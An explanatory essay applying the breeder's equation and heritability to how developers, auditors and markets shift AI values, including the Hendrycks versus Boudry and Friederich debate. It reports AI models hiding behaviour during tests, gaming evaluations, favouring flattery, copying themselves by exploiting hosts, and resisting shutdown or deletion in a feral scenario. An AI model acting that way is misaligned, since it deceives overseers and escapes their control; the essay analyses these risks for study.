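# Artificial selection as a model for steering AI values

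## The breeder's equation and how it maps onto AI development

Artificial selection is changing a population by choosing which of its members reproduce. Farmers have bred crops and livestock this way for thousands of years. Since the early twentieth century, they have also been able to use equations from quantitative genetics, the branch of biology that studies measurable traits such as weight or milk yield. With these equations, breeders can predict how much a trait will change in the next generation if they breed only some of their animals.

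Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make similar choices. They train several versions of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then keep some and build later models from those. The versions differ in capability and in what people loosely call values, such as how readily a model admits a mistake, flatters its user or helps with a crime. Treating a value as a breeder treats milk yield requires a value score (z), which is a number for how strongly a model shows the value, and a procedure for measuring it.

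If the models that leave successors score differently on a trait from the rest, and the successors resemble them, the average score will shift. Developers, auditors and regulators can try to cause such a shift on purpose, which is steering. Buyers, users and investors also cause shifts, mostly unintentionally, through what they use and pay for, and this is market selection. The breeder's equation can measure both kinds of shift on the same scale.

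### One herd, one generation

The genetics textbook page *Predicting the Response to Selection* uses a dairy herd as its example. The average cow gives 80 litres of milk a week. The farmer breeds only from the best cows, which average 120 litres. The gap of 40 litres between the chosen cows and the whole herd is the selection differential, S. The daughters average 100 litres, 20 more than the old herd, and this gain is the response, R. So the daughters kept half of their mothers' advantage. Breeders call that fraction the heritability, h², and the relation between the three numbers is the breeder's equation:

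R = h²S, or in the herd, 20 = 0.5 × 40.

(The example passes over the bulls. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, averages the differential over both parents, so bulls taken at random would halve it.)

Dividing an observed response by the differential gives the realized heritability, which was 0.5 in the herd. If the heritability has already been estimated, multiplying it by the differential predicts the response. The geneticist G. A. Clayton and his colleagues estimated the heritability of bristle number in a population of fruit flies at 0.52. The population averaged 35.3 bristles, and they bred from flies that averaged 40.6. The equation predicted an average of 38.1 bristles in the offspring, and they counted 37.9.

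The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* traces elements of the equation to Karl Pearson in 1903 and its popularity to the animal breeder Jay Lush in 1937. The equation depends on two assumptions. First, the relationship between parents' and offspring's traits must be linear, so that an extra litre of milk from a mother predicts the same increase in her daughters' yield whether her own yield is low or high. Second, the average must not change between generations without selection. This is doubtful for AI, because developers also push successors in a chosen direction regardless of which parents they started from.

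### Intensity, accuracy and spread

A differential of 40 litres could come from a ruthless cull of a uniform herd or a mild cull of a very mixed one. To tell these apart, one can split S into three factors:

S = iρσ

The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen candidates' average lies above the average of all candidates on the selector's measure, in standard deviations. If the measure follows a bell curve and the selector keeps everything above a cut-off, the intensity depends only on the fraction kept. In Walsh's figures, keeping the top half gives 0.80, the top fifth 1.40, the top twentieth 2.06 and the top hundredth 2.67. Going from the top twentieth to the top hundredth means rejecting far more candidates for a fairly small gain in intensity.

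The accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between the selector's measure and the true value score. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the value score among the candidates. By simple regression, a candidate one standard deviation above the mean on the measure is, on average, ρσ above the mean on the value score. The chosen candidates average i standard deviations above the mean on the measure, so they average iρσ above the mean on the value score.

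If the farmer keeps the top fifth of the herd and has perfect milk records, i is 1.40, ρ is 1, and the spread must be about 29 litres for S to be 40. If the records correlate only 0.5 with true yield, the same cull gives a differential of 20 litres and a response of 10, both half of what perfect records would give.

Breeding textbooks usually write the equation as R = i·r·σ_A. Here σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values, the part of each animal's trait that it passes to its offspring, and r is the correlation between the selector's measure and the breeding value. So r combines the losses from imperfect measurement and partial heritability. When measurement errors are unrelated to heredity, r = ρh and σ_A = hσ. Substituting gives R = i·ρh·hσ = h²·iρσ, so the two forms agree.

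Separating the two losses is useful for AI because different people can reduce them. An auditor can raise ρ with a better test, while h² depends on how developers build the next model. However, r does not always equal ρh. Breeders sometimes judge a bull by his offspring, and with enough offspring that measure correlates almost perfectly with his breeding value but much less with his own trait. The textbook form is safer in such cases.

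In an exercise from Walsh, a breeder keeps the top 5% of each generation, selecting on a trait with a heritability of 0.25. With the selection intensity i rounded to 2, the mean moves half a standard deviation per generation, so a shift of five standard deviations takes ten generations. How long that is in years depends on the generation interval, the average age of parents when their young are born. Breeders can select more accurately if they wait to test offspring and relatives, but waiting lengthens the interval.

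### The general bookkeeping

Behind the breeder's equation stands a more general one, which the theorist George Price published in 1970. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it, with the bar marking an average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The weight w is a parent's relative contribution to the next generation, scaled to average one, and Δz is the offspring's trait value minus its parent's. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when high scorers leave more successors. The expectation is the transmission term, which covers every systematic difference between parents and their successors. In the herd, the selection term is +40 litres and the transmission term is −20, because the daughters fall halfway back toward the herd average.

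The selection term is the selection differential (S), provided each parent is weighted by its number of offspring. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example in which five chosen parents average 37 on a trait and the population averages 30, so the unweighted S is 7. But the best parent has one offspring and the two weakest have five each, so weighting lowers S to 4.7. At a heritability of 0.3, the expected response falls from 2.1 to 1.4, which means a breeder who ignored fertility would have overestimated it by half.

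Gardner stresses that Price's equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions, so forecasting with it requires further assumptions, such as the linear relationship between parents and offspring in the breeder's equation. It also applies beyond genetics, to any two collections where each member of the second can be assigned to a parent in the first.

### From cows to models

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) maps biological terms onto AI one by one. The organism is a whole trained model with frozen weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Reproduction is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs) or the training of the next generation. The correspondence below has a few changes to fit the terms used here.

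| Quantity | In the herd | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Litres of milk a week | Value score (z) |
| Candidates | All the cows | Variants: the models or saved training stages among which somebody chooses |
| Parents | The cows the farmer breeds from | Models whose weights, outputs or training recipe go into later models |
| Successors | Their daughters | The later models, which together with their ancestors form a lineage |
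| Generation | Birth of a cow to birth of her calf | One cycle from a set of candidate or deployed models to the models built from them |

The match is loosest in the row for parents. A calf has two known parents, but a model may take its weights from one predecessor and its training text from several others, which makes it hard to say what heritability means. The paper also qualifies the whole comparison, describing its assumptions as more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. These include the assumptions that a model's success does not depend much on which rivals are around and that the demands on models stay stable.

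In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) interprets the weight w as the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. People can set that amount even when AI systems write the designs. From here on, "selector" therefore means anyone whose decision changes how much later development builds on a given model.

### Who chooses, among how many, on what measure

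**Filtering training answers.** The earliest selection happens inside a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, software scores them by a rule the developer set, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treated the answers as the population and derived Price's equation for it. They had a small model write eight answers to each of 16 arithmetic questions in each of 100 updates, and rewarded only correctness. They also tracked sycophancy, here the tendency to move towards a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it. The covariance between this trait and the change in each answer's probability closely accounted for the measured change in sycophancy.

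Because the equation is an identity, the good fit mostly shows that one can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. The equation is more useful for showing how a trait that is not directly rewarded can rise or fall because it correlates with one that is. The population here consists of answers, whereas *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* treats everything inside one training run as the development of a single organism. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a selection differential among answers and one among models are different quantities, so one cannot simply add them.

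Developers choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and among finished variants. They can have many to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena is a website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result.

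The best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean on average. A company that tested 27 variants and released only the one voters preferred most would thus select about as intensely as a breeder who keeps one animal in twenty. The effect on another trait, such as honesty, depends on how votes correlate with that trait among the variants. If voters reward flattery, the correlation with honesty may well be negative, which would make the selection differential S for honesty negative too.

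When a model has to pass an audit, there is often only one candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests on several snapshots during training, but the company's final judgement on catastrophic risk was about a single release candidate, considered alongside the trend across earlier snapshots. Anthropic ran most of the tests, and outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran others. One of the main measures of values was an automated behavioural audit, on which Opus 5 scored better overall than three earlier Claude models.

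Judging a single candidate can still be a form of selection, because rejecting it leaves an older model as the likely parent of the next one. The intensity of selection depends on how often candidates fail. It is only about 0.11 when 95 in 100 pass, and rises to 2.06 when five in 100 pass. Selection also depends on accuracy, which can fall if practice on the test inflates the scores. To prevent this, Anthropic kept the prompts and tools of its alignment tests separate from those it used in training, except where it marked otherwise.

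**Licensing or banning a release.** A regulator with this power would choose among the models developers submit, probably one at a time, based on test results and risk assessments. The selection differential, S, is calculated the same way as for the audit. But S depends on which models leave successors, and a model can do that without being sold. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data generated by other models. If a ban only kept a model from customers, its developer could still train other models on its outputs, and S could be much smaller than the list of bans suggests.

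When a developer retires a model, it chooses among the few of its own still in service, presumably based more on running costs and remaining demand than on values. Retirement removes a model from the parents only if nobody keeps building from it. Removal from a leaderboard is a weaker form of retirement. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had been silently dropped from Chatbot Arena, while the site officially listed 47 as deprecated. The models lost exposure and user feedback when the site's organizers removed them, but their makers had not withdrawn them, so they were still available as parents.

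**Purchases by customers.** Millions of customers choose among the models on the market by price, speed, quality or habit, and rarely think of themselves as selecting anything. The choice is wide. Singh and colleagues, for example, studied Arena records that covered models from 42 providers. Unlike a pass-or-fail audit, purchases select by degree. A model that sells well brings in money for successors, which raises its weight w, while one that sells badly may get a single cheap update. This is the fertility correction from the breeding example. An auditor may approve the five best-behaved models, but customers may spend most of their money on the worst-behaved of the five.

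When several selectors act in turn on the same set of models, their differentials add up. If audits raise the mean honesty score of the surviving models by 3 points, and buyers then lower the purchase-weighted mean by 4 because they favour the less honest survivors, the net differential is −1. With a heritability of 0.5, the successors start with a mean score half a point below that of the original candidates. Anyone who wants to steer a value therefore needs to know whether steering or the market produces the larger selection differential, and how much of the net differential the successors inherit.

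## Is AI development breeding or natural selection?

The example of the honesty scores treated audits and buyers as independent pressures pushing in opposite directions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that the two are linked, because developers under competition choose the models that keep them in business. On this view, most of what looks like steering is market selection. Critics answer that people still decide which models get successors, which makes AI development closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Both sides accept that AI models evolve by some form of selection, but they disagree about what kind of AI will result.

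### The case for natural selection

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate more than others. In terms of the breeder's equation, the spread σ and the heritability h² must be above zero, and the selection differential S must not be zero.

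AI meets these conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different models, so there will be many kinds. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. People also copy or imitate some models more than others. The conditions are not demanding, since Hendrycks finds that musical genres and car designs meet them too.

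They show that traits will shift, but not in which direction. To predict the direction, Hendrycks needs a second premise, that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. He calls an agent's behavior selfish if it spreads the agent's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. He imagines that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others only tell them not to get caught. The second group of agents can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so they will tend to do better and rivals will copy them.

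In an appendix, Hendrycks gives several reasons why refusing to build agents with selfish traits may not help. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Agents without selfish traits may be less competitive, and other developers can still build selfish ones. Once people depend on an AI system, it may also be too late to replace it, much as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

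He then sees no useful difference between artificial and natural selection when a developer picks an AI because it is more competitive, and he concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that anyone who considers natural selection negligible here must argue either that it will not happen or that it will be weak, meaning that AI will adapt slowly, with few different agents and little competition.

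### The case for domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" during his argument. His premises use a broad definition that also covers dog breeding, while his conclusion about selfishness relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody picks the parents. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing, and Soviet geneticists bred tame foxes by choosing the parents in a similar way. Such breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions but produces roughly the opposite of what Hendrycks fears.

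Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better comparison, and their test for it is who controls reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI models are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 on its own. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select systems for lethality, as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

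They also answer the objection that models may behave well only during tests. A model needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them, so hiding cannot explain where the aims came from. This is a fair point about origins, but the aims could also come from training, and a selector who cannot detect them has the same problem whatever their source.

The comparison with dogs rebuts Hendrycks's argument only if the people doing the selecting want something other than what competition rewards. Boudry and Friederich therefore turn to other risky technologies. Airlines competed hard for passengers, yet flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators set standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

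Aviation shows that competition doesn't have to erode safety. But a plane crash is public, and passengers can switch airlines. A person who believes a chatbot's false answer may never discover the mistake and so have no reason to switch. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has more uses and engineers understand less of how it works. They do not think either difference would make AI selfish.

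### Breeding with and without a goal

People can control reproduction without intending the result. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal such as finer wool in sheep, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep their best animals. In one of his examples, a man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs with no plan to alter the breed, but it changes over the generations. Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin used unconscious selection to move his argument from deliberate breeding to natural selection.

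A release decision can select methodically for one value and unconsciously for another. Suppose a developer methodically selects for refusal by rejecting every variant that helps with dangerous requests too often, then releases whichever remaining variant users liked best in trials. If users like flattery, the second step also selects for flattery, although nobody set out to increase it. Meta's choice among its Chatbot Arena variants was presumably methodical selection for votes and unconscious selection for whatever traits correlate with votes.

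Unconscious selection can be as strong as deliberate selection, because the breeder's equation doesn't depend on intention. If user votes correlate 0.5 with flattery, selecting on votes shifts flattery as much as selecting equally strongly on a flattery test whose scores also correlate 0.5 with flattery.

### The 2026 exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, reopened the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, but Müller and his colleagues are less confident that breeders will stay in control.

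A cow bred to give more milk is no better at escaping from the farm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the argument that farmers selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, far beyond the best human players, without making them harder to control.

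In breeding terms, this is a dispute about the correlation between capability and controllability, since selecting for one trait also shifts traits correlated with it. Suppose developers keep the top fifth of variants on capability, which gives a selection intensity of 1.40, and controllability scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the correlation is −0.2, the selection differential for controllability is 1.40 × −0.2 × 10 = −2.8 points, even though nobody selected against it. If the correlation is zero, selecting for capability produces no expected change in controllability.

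Neither side estimates the correlation. Chess computers are evidence that it can be near zero, but they are weak evidence about models that write software and operate computers, because they only play chess. Boudry also cites an argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, since newer models score higher on alignment tests. That would mean developers select for controllability as well as capability, though the higher scores are reassuring only if the tests are still accurate.

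Müller and his co-authors also object that there is no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all select. A company may choose docile models, and a platform may later choose the versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often choosing unconsciously, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

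Selectors' tastes differ, but any preference that most of them share will still have a cumulative effect. If nearly all of them prefer models that keep users talking, that trait will increase across the population. Boudry accepts that selection for engagement could do harm and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He blames such harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution. For an auditor trying to reverse the trend, the size of the shift matters more than whether intentions or blind evolution caused it.

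Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry mostly grants this in *What Does AI Want?* but points out that breeders always worked that way. They selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

Selection does not require understanding the mechanism behind a trait, but it does require observing the trait. Breeders can measure a dairy cow's milk every day. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss the failure about 99% of the time. The test's accuracy for that trait is close to zero, and rejecting more variants will hardly help. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar problem in crops, where breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes because a dormant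 gene had become active again.

### Two firms and one equation

Whether we call AI development breeding or natural selection matters little, as two hypothetical firms illustrate. Each trains a large batch of variants with a mean honesty score of 60 and a spread of 10 points, then builds its next models from the top fifth. One firm ranks its variants by expected profit, while the other ranks them by an honesty test and accepts lower profits. The heritability is 0.5 for both. For each firm, ρ is the accuracy of its ranking as a measure of honesty, whether it ranks by profit or by the test.

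| Firm and circumstances | ρ | S = 1.40 × ρ × 10 | R = 0.5 × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit firm, customers notice false answers and leave | 0.3 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Profit firm, customers prefer flattery | −0.3 | −4.2 | −2.1 |
| Honesty firm, good test | 0.6 | +8.4 | +4.2 |
| Honesty firm, test that variants have learned to pass | 0.1 | +1.4 | +0.7 |

People control reproduction in all four rows, so Boudry and Friederich would count every row as domestication. Hendrycks would presumably call both profit rows natural selection, but honesty rises in one and falls in the other. When customers notice false answers, honesty rises three times as much at the firm that selects for profit as at the firm that selects for honesty with a bad test.

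*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model. Its agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best for further learning. If the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour, even as their measured performance improves. Natural selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the error caused by this deliberate selection, though perhaps slowly. This correction depends on the assumption that the right behaviour also makes a population grow fastest, which would not hold in a market where flattery sells.

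Hendrycks's point about competition applies when the two firms share a market. Suppose customers prefer flattery and the honesty firm has the good test. If expected profits have a spread of $10 million among the variants, and the profit firm forecasts them perfectly, its chosen variants earn $14 million more than its batch average. The honesty firm's chosen variants earn about $2.5 million less than its batch average, assuming the test relates to profit only through honesty. Choosing for honesty instead of profit therefore costs about $16.5 million per generation.

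After one generation, the profit firm's models average 57.9 on honesty and the honesty firm's average 64.2. If each firm serves half the users, the average across users is about 61, up from 60. But if the honesty firm can afford less development and its share of users drops to a quarter, the average falls to 59.5, even though the firm's own models improved. The honesty firm needs a third of the users to keep the average at 60. So Hendrycks is right that a firm can select successfully for a value while the market moves the other way. Whether this happens depends on the firm's market share and on what customers reward, and competition alone does not determine either.

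### When nobody does the choosing

The distinction between breeding and natural selection matters more once models reproduce without human permission, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. No one would be choosing models by a measure that could be improved. Selection would directly favor the models best at getting copied and avoiding deletion.

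Attempts to delete self-reproducing AI systems could favor those that are best at evading deletion. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares imperfect control of AI reproduction to antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry agrees, and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will go feral, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

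The two sides differ on how close the ecosystem scenario is. In their reply, Müller and his co-authors cite work in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without explicit prompting and in others by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say that these abilities did not come from evolution but do allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. Their original paper also pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose software agents rewrite their own code, as a step in that direction. Boudry objects that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents get successors, so it is still breeding by the criterion of who controls reproduction.

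Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI systems ran their own development, selection need not be blind, because the systems could plan their successors. The breeder's equation would still apply, with the AI as selector, and the result would depend on the criteria it used to rank the candidates. Harris expects people to keep allocating the computing power, at least at first.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and his co-authors want all AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control. Either rule needs a way to tell when a system has come too close to evolving on its own. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot easily apply the breeder and ecosystem categories until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing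 safety checks, covering both the model and the software around it.

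## What it means for a value to be heritable between models

The examples so far assumed a heritability of 0.5. A dairy farmer can check such a figure because milk yield is easy to measure and every calf has a known mother. With AI models, the heritability someone calculates depends on how they define the trait and which models they count as parents.

### Which score

A value score can be based on what a model says about itself, how it behaves in tests or how it behaves with real users. A value's heritability may differ between these measures. Suppose a developer trains all its models on the same written statement about honesty. The models will describe honesty in much the same words, so their questionnaire scores will hardly differ, but the rate at which they mislead users may still vary a lot and be heritable. A developer who chose parent models by questionnaire would then have little variation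 to select from.

Scores from real use depend on the users as well as the model. A model popular with lonely people may flatter more than one popular with programmers. If its successor keeps the same users, the two models will score alike even if training passed nothing on.

Tests can compare models by giving them all the same prompts, but those prompts cover only a small part of what a model does. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* similarly argues that researchers can determine exactly which situations a model treats as different only in a laboratory where they can list every input. For commercial models, they have to rely on rough proxies.

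According to Iowa State University's *Selection Response*, heritability in plant breeding means little until the breeder specifies the units selected, the units in which the response appears and the reference population. For models, this means scoring parents and successors by the same procedure and saying which models the estimate covers. Developers have an advantage over breeders because stored weights don't age, so if the test changes, they can run the old models through the new version.

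### Which parents

A new model can take after older ones through several channels:

- Weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so whatever the parent learned is there at the start. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to the inheritance of acquired characters, which Lamarck proposed and biology rejected.
- Outputs. Developers train new models on answers that older ones wrote, or have older models grade the new one's answers. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data for alignment training was synthetic.
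- Merging. Developers can average the weights of several models. If only one of four parents has learned something, averaging shrinks that change to a quarter of its size.
- Written principles. A developer may describe in a document how its models should behave, then use the document to write or grade training examples.
- The training recipe. *Task Ecologies* also counts architecture, datasets and training methods as inherited structure. Methods can spread sideways too, when one laboratory copies another.

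Training a successor on a model's answers can pass on different traits than starting it from the model's weights. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers. By the arithmetic Gilestro uses for rare items, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one example. The habit may therefore be missing from the text a successor trains on, but a successor that starts from the model's weights starts with the habit.

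Gilestro argues that merging models by averaging them dilutes rare traits. Fleeming Jenkin, a critic of Darwin, raised the same problem for heredity. He objected that if offspring were simply an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare favourable trait until it disappeared. Genes avoid this because offspring inherit each one whole or not at all. Averaging models also tends to make successors more alike, which leaves less variation for the next round of selection.

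With more than one parent, a single heritability may not be enough. Breeders can simply average the selection differentials of the two parents, as Walsh (2016) does, because a calf gets half its genes from each. No such rule fixes the shares for a model that takes its weights from one predecessor and its training answers from another, so each channel needs its own slope:

R = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂

Suppose the developer chooses a weights parent that is 4 points more honest than the average candidate, and the slope for that parent is 0.5. To save money, it takes the training answers from a model that is 6 points less honest than average, for which the slope is 0.3. The response is (0.5 × 4) − (0.3 × 6) = 0.2 points. Someone who recorded only the weights parent would divide 0.2 by 4 and conclude that honesty has a heritability of 0.05.

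### The slope

For the simplest case, take five parent models that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on an honesty test. The developer builds one successor from each, and these score 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75. Each extra 0.1 in a parent goes with an extra 0.05 in its successor, so the slope is 0.5. Writing z for the parent's score and z′ for the successor's, the general formula is:

h² = Cov(z, z′) / Var(z)

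In the example, the covariance is 0.02 and the variance of the parents' scores is 0.04.

Heritability can be measured as the slope of the regression of offspring on parents. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this slope assumes nothing about how inheritance works, so it can be used for models, which have no genes. Textbooks often define heritability instead as the share of a trait's variance that is due to genes, but even in biology, Heywood (2005), in *An exact form of the breeder's equation*, regards that share as an approximation to the slope.

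A slope of 0.5 does not mean that a successor gets half of its parent's honesty. The parent at 0.8 is 0.3 above the parents' average, and its successor is 0.15 above the successors' average. Heritability is about differences between models, so it can be undefined for a value that every model passes on perfectly. If all the parents refuse every request for help with nerve agents, and so do all their successors, both the covariance and the variance are zero, and zero divided by zero has no value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* accordingly reserves the word "heritable" for traits that vary. (Harris uses an all-or-nothing definition instead, by which a trait is heritable if every possible successor of a program with the trait also has it.)

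The same reasoning applies to written principles. If every successor trains on the same document, the document may change all their scores, but it doesn't make the successors of honest parents more honest than the rest. Written principles add to the slope only when lineages train on different documents.

*Heritability in the genomics era* (2008) defines heritability as a property of a population, so a high figure in one population does not guarantee a high figure in another. Similar traits often have similar heritabilities in different populations of a species. For AI models, though, the figure can change completely depending on which models are counted. Suppose company A's three models score 38, 40 and 42 out of 100, and each of their successors scores 40. Company B's models score 78, 80 and 82, and each of their successors scores 80. The slope is about 0.99 across all six pairs but zero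 within either company. Company A would not raise its successors' scores by building on its best model, but a regulator who let only company B build successors would raise the average from 60 to 80.

The slope also doesn't show why successors resemble their parents. Company B might have better weights, a better document or a more careful staff. Mouse breeders have the same problem. Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, estimated the heritability of six-week weight as about 47% from mothers and 27% from fathers, after adjusting for the greater variation among males. He attributed the gap to a maternal effect, which is a mother's influence on her young beyond the genes she passes on. A developer's staff and habits could likewise make two models similar even if the newer one took nothing from the older one's weights or outputs.

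In biology, heritability lies between 0 and 1, but the slope for models can fall outside that range. If later training exaggerates whatever tendency a model starts with, the successors will differ from one another more than their parents did, and the slope will exceed 1.

Noise in the parents' scores has the opposite effect, because it flattens the slope. If a fifth of the variance in those scores is random error, a true slope of 0.5 will appear as 0.4. Multiplying the flattened slope by iρσ would count the error twice, since the accuracy ρ already accounts for it. Noise in the successors' scores makes the estimate less certain but doesn't bias it.

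### When everything rises at once

A trait can be highly heritable and still change for reasons unrelated to selection. Human height has a heritability of about 0.8. In the mid-nineteenth century, white American men were about 9 cm taller than Dutch men. By the end of the twentieth century, Dutch men were about 5 cm taller, probably because of their environment rather than their genes.

The five models show how such a change can mislead a developer. Their scores average 0.5, but the successors' scores average 0.6, because training added 0.1 to every successor whichever parent it came from. This is the training push, δ, and the breeder's equation needs it as an extra term:

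R = h²S + δ

Suppose the developer builds only on the top two models. They average 0.7, so the selection differential S is 0.2. Their successors also average 0.7, so the response R is 0.2. Dividing R by S gives a realized heritability of 1.0, although the slope is 0.5. The developer would conclude that the successors inherited the parents' full advantage, when half the improvement would have happened without selection.

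Breeders guard against this by breeding a control line from unselected parents under the same conditions. Here, the control line consists of the successors of all five models. The table also includes a line bred from the bottom two.

| Parents | S | R | R/S | R minus the control's R, divided by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All five (control) | 0 | +0.1 | undefined | – |
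| Bottom two | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the control, honesty looks fully heritable when selecting upwards and not heritable at all when selecting downwards. Subtracting the control's response gives a heritability of 0.5 in both cases. Comparing the top and bottom lines also cancels out the push. Their successors differ by 0.2 and their parents by 0.4, which again gives 0.5.

A heritable trait can be selected for and still not increase on average, if something else lowers it in each generation. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth has a heritability of 0.74 and the rich have more offspring. Average wealth still stays the same, because offspring tend to be poorer than their parents. Similarly, an AI developer could choose honest models as parents every time and see no increase in honesty, because training for some other goal keeps reducing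 it.

For models, a control line means giving unselected parents the same further training as the chosen ones, with the same data and compute. This is affordable for small models, but few companies would pay to build a flagship from a parent they had rejected. Retesting the old models is much cheaper, but it only corrects for changes in the test and can't separate the effect of the further training from the effect of selection.

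Controls can also fail to remove the effect of a change in conditions. *Importance of genotype by environment interaction with reference to control populations* warns that selected animals may come to respond differently from the controls when conditions change. If new training raises the scores of honest models by 0.15 and those of average models, the control, by 0.1, subtracting the control's gain leaves 0.05 of the training's effect in the estimate.

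The slope can give a wrong prediction if the chosen parents pass on their traits differently from the rest. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three short individuals have short offspring and two tall ones have tall offspring. A third tall individual has seven offspring, three of them short, while the others have one each. The slope across all six parents is 0.86 and the selection differential is 0.25, so the breeder's equation predicts that the average will rise by about 0.21, but it doesn't change.

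Something similar could happen in AI if developers retrain their best-selling models much more heavily than the others. A slope measured mostly on lightly retrained models would then overstate what the best-sellers pass on. Godfrey-Smith considers it reasonable to weight each parent by its number of offspring when calculating heritability, though the estimate then depends on which parents were selected. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* keeps the ordinary slope and accounts for such effects in separate terms.

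### How many pairs an estimate needs

Even with a good control, a handful of models gives a very rough estimate. If parents and successors have equal variances, the slope b equals their correlation, and its standard error from n pairs is:

SE = √((1 − b²)/(n − 2))

For a slope of 0.5 and ten pairs, the standard error is √(0.75/8), or about 0.31. The range within two standard errors of the slope is about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes both 0 and 1, so ten pairs aren't enough to distinguish a value that successors don't inherit from one they inherit in full. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires 77 pairs.

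Field biologists work with errors of roughly that size. *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations* reports standard errors between 0.09 and 0.16 for eight body measurements in a natural population of birds. Those errors were small enough to show that wing length is heritable, with an estimate of 0.76. But the estimate for bill depth was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.16, so its true heritability could have been zero or 0.3.

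Experimenters can estimate heritability more precisely by choosing parent models whose scores differ widely. If the relationship between parent and successor scores is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, doubling the spread of the parents' scores halves the standard error of the slope. Experimenters can also train several successors from each parent with different random seeds to see how much successors vary by chance. Testing one successor several times measures only the noise in the test.

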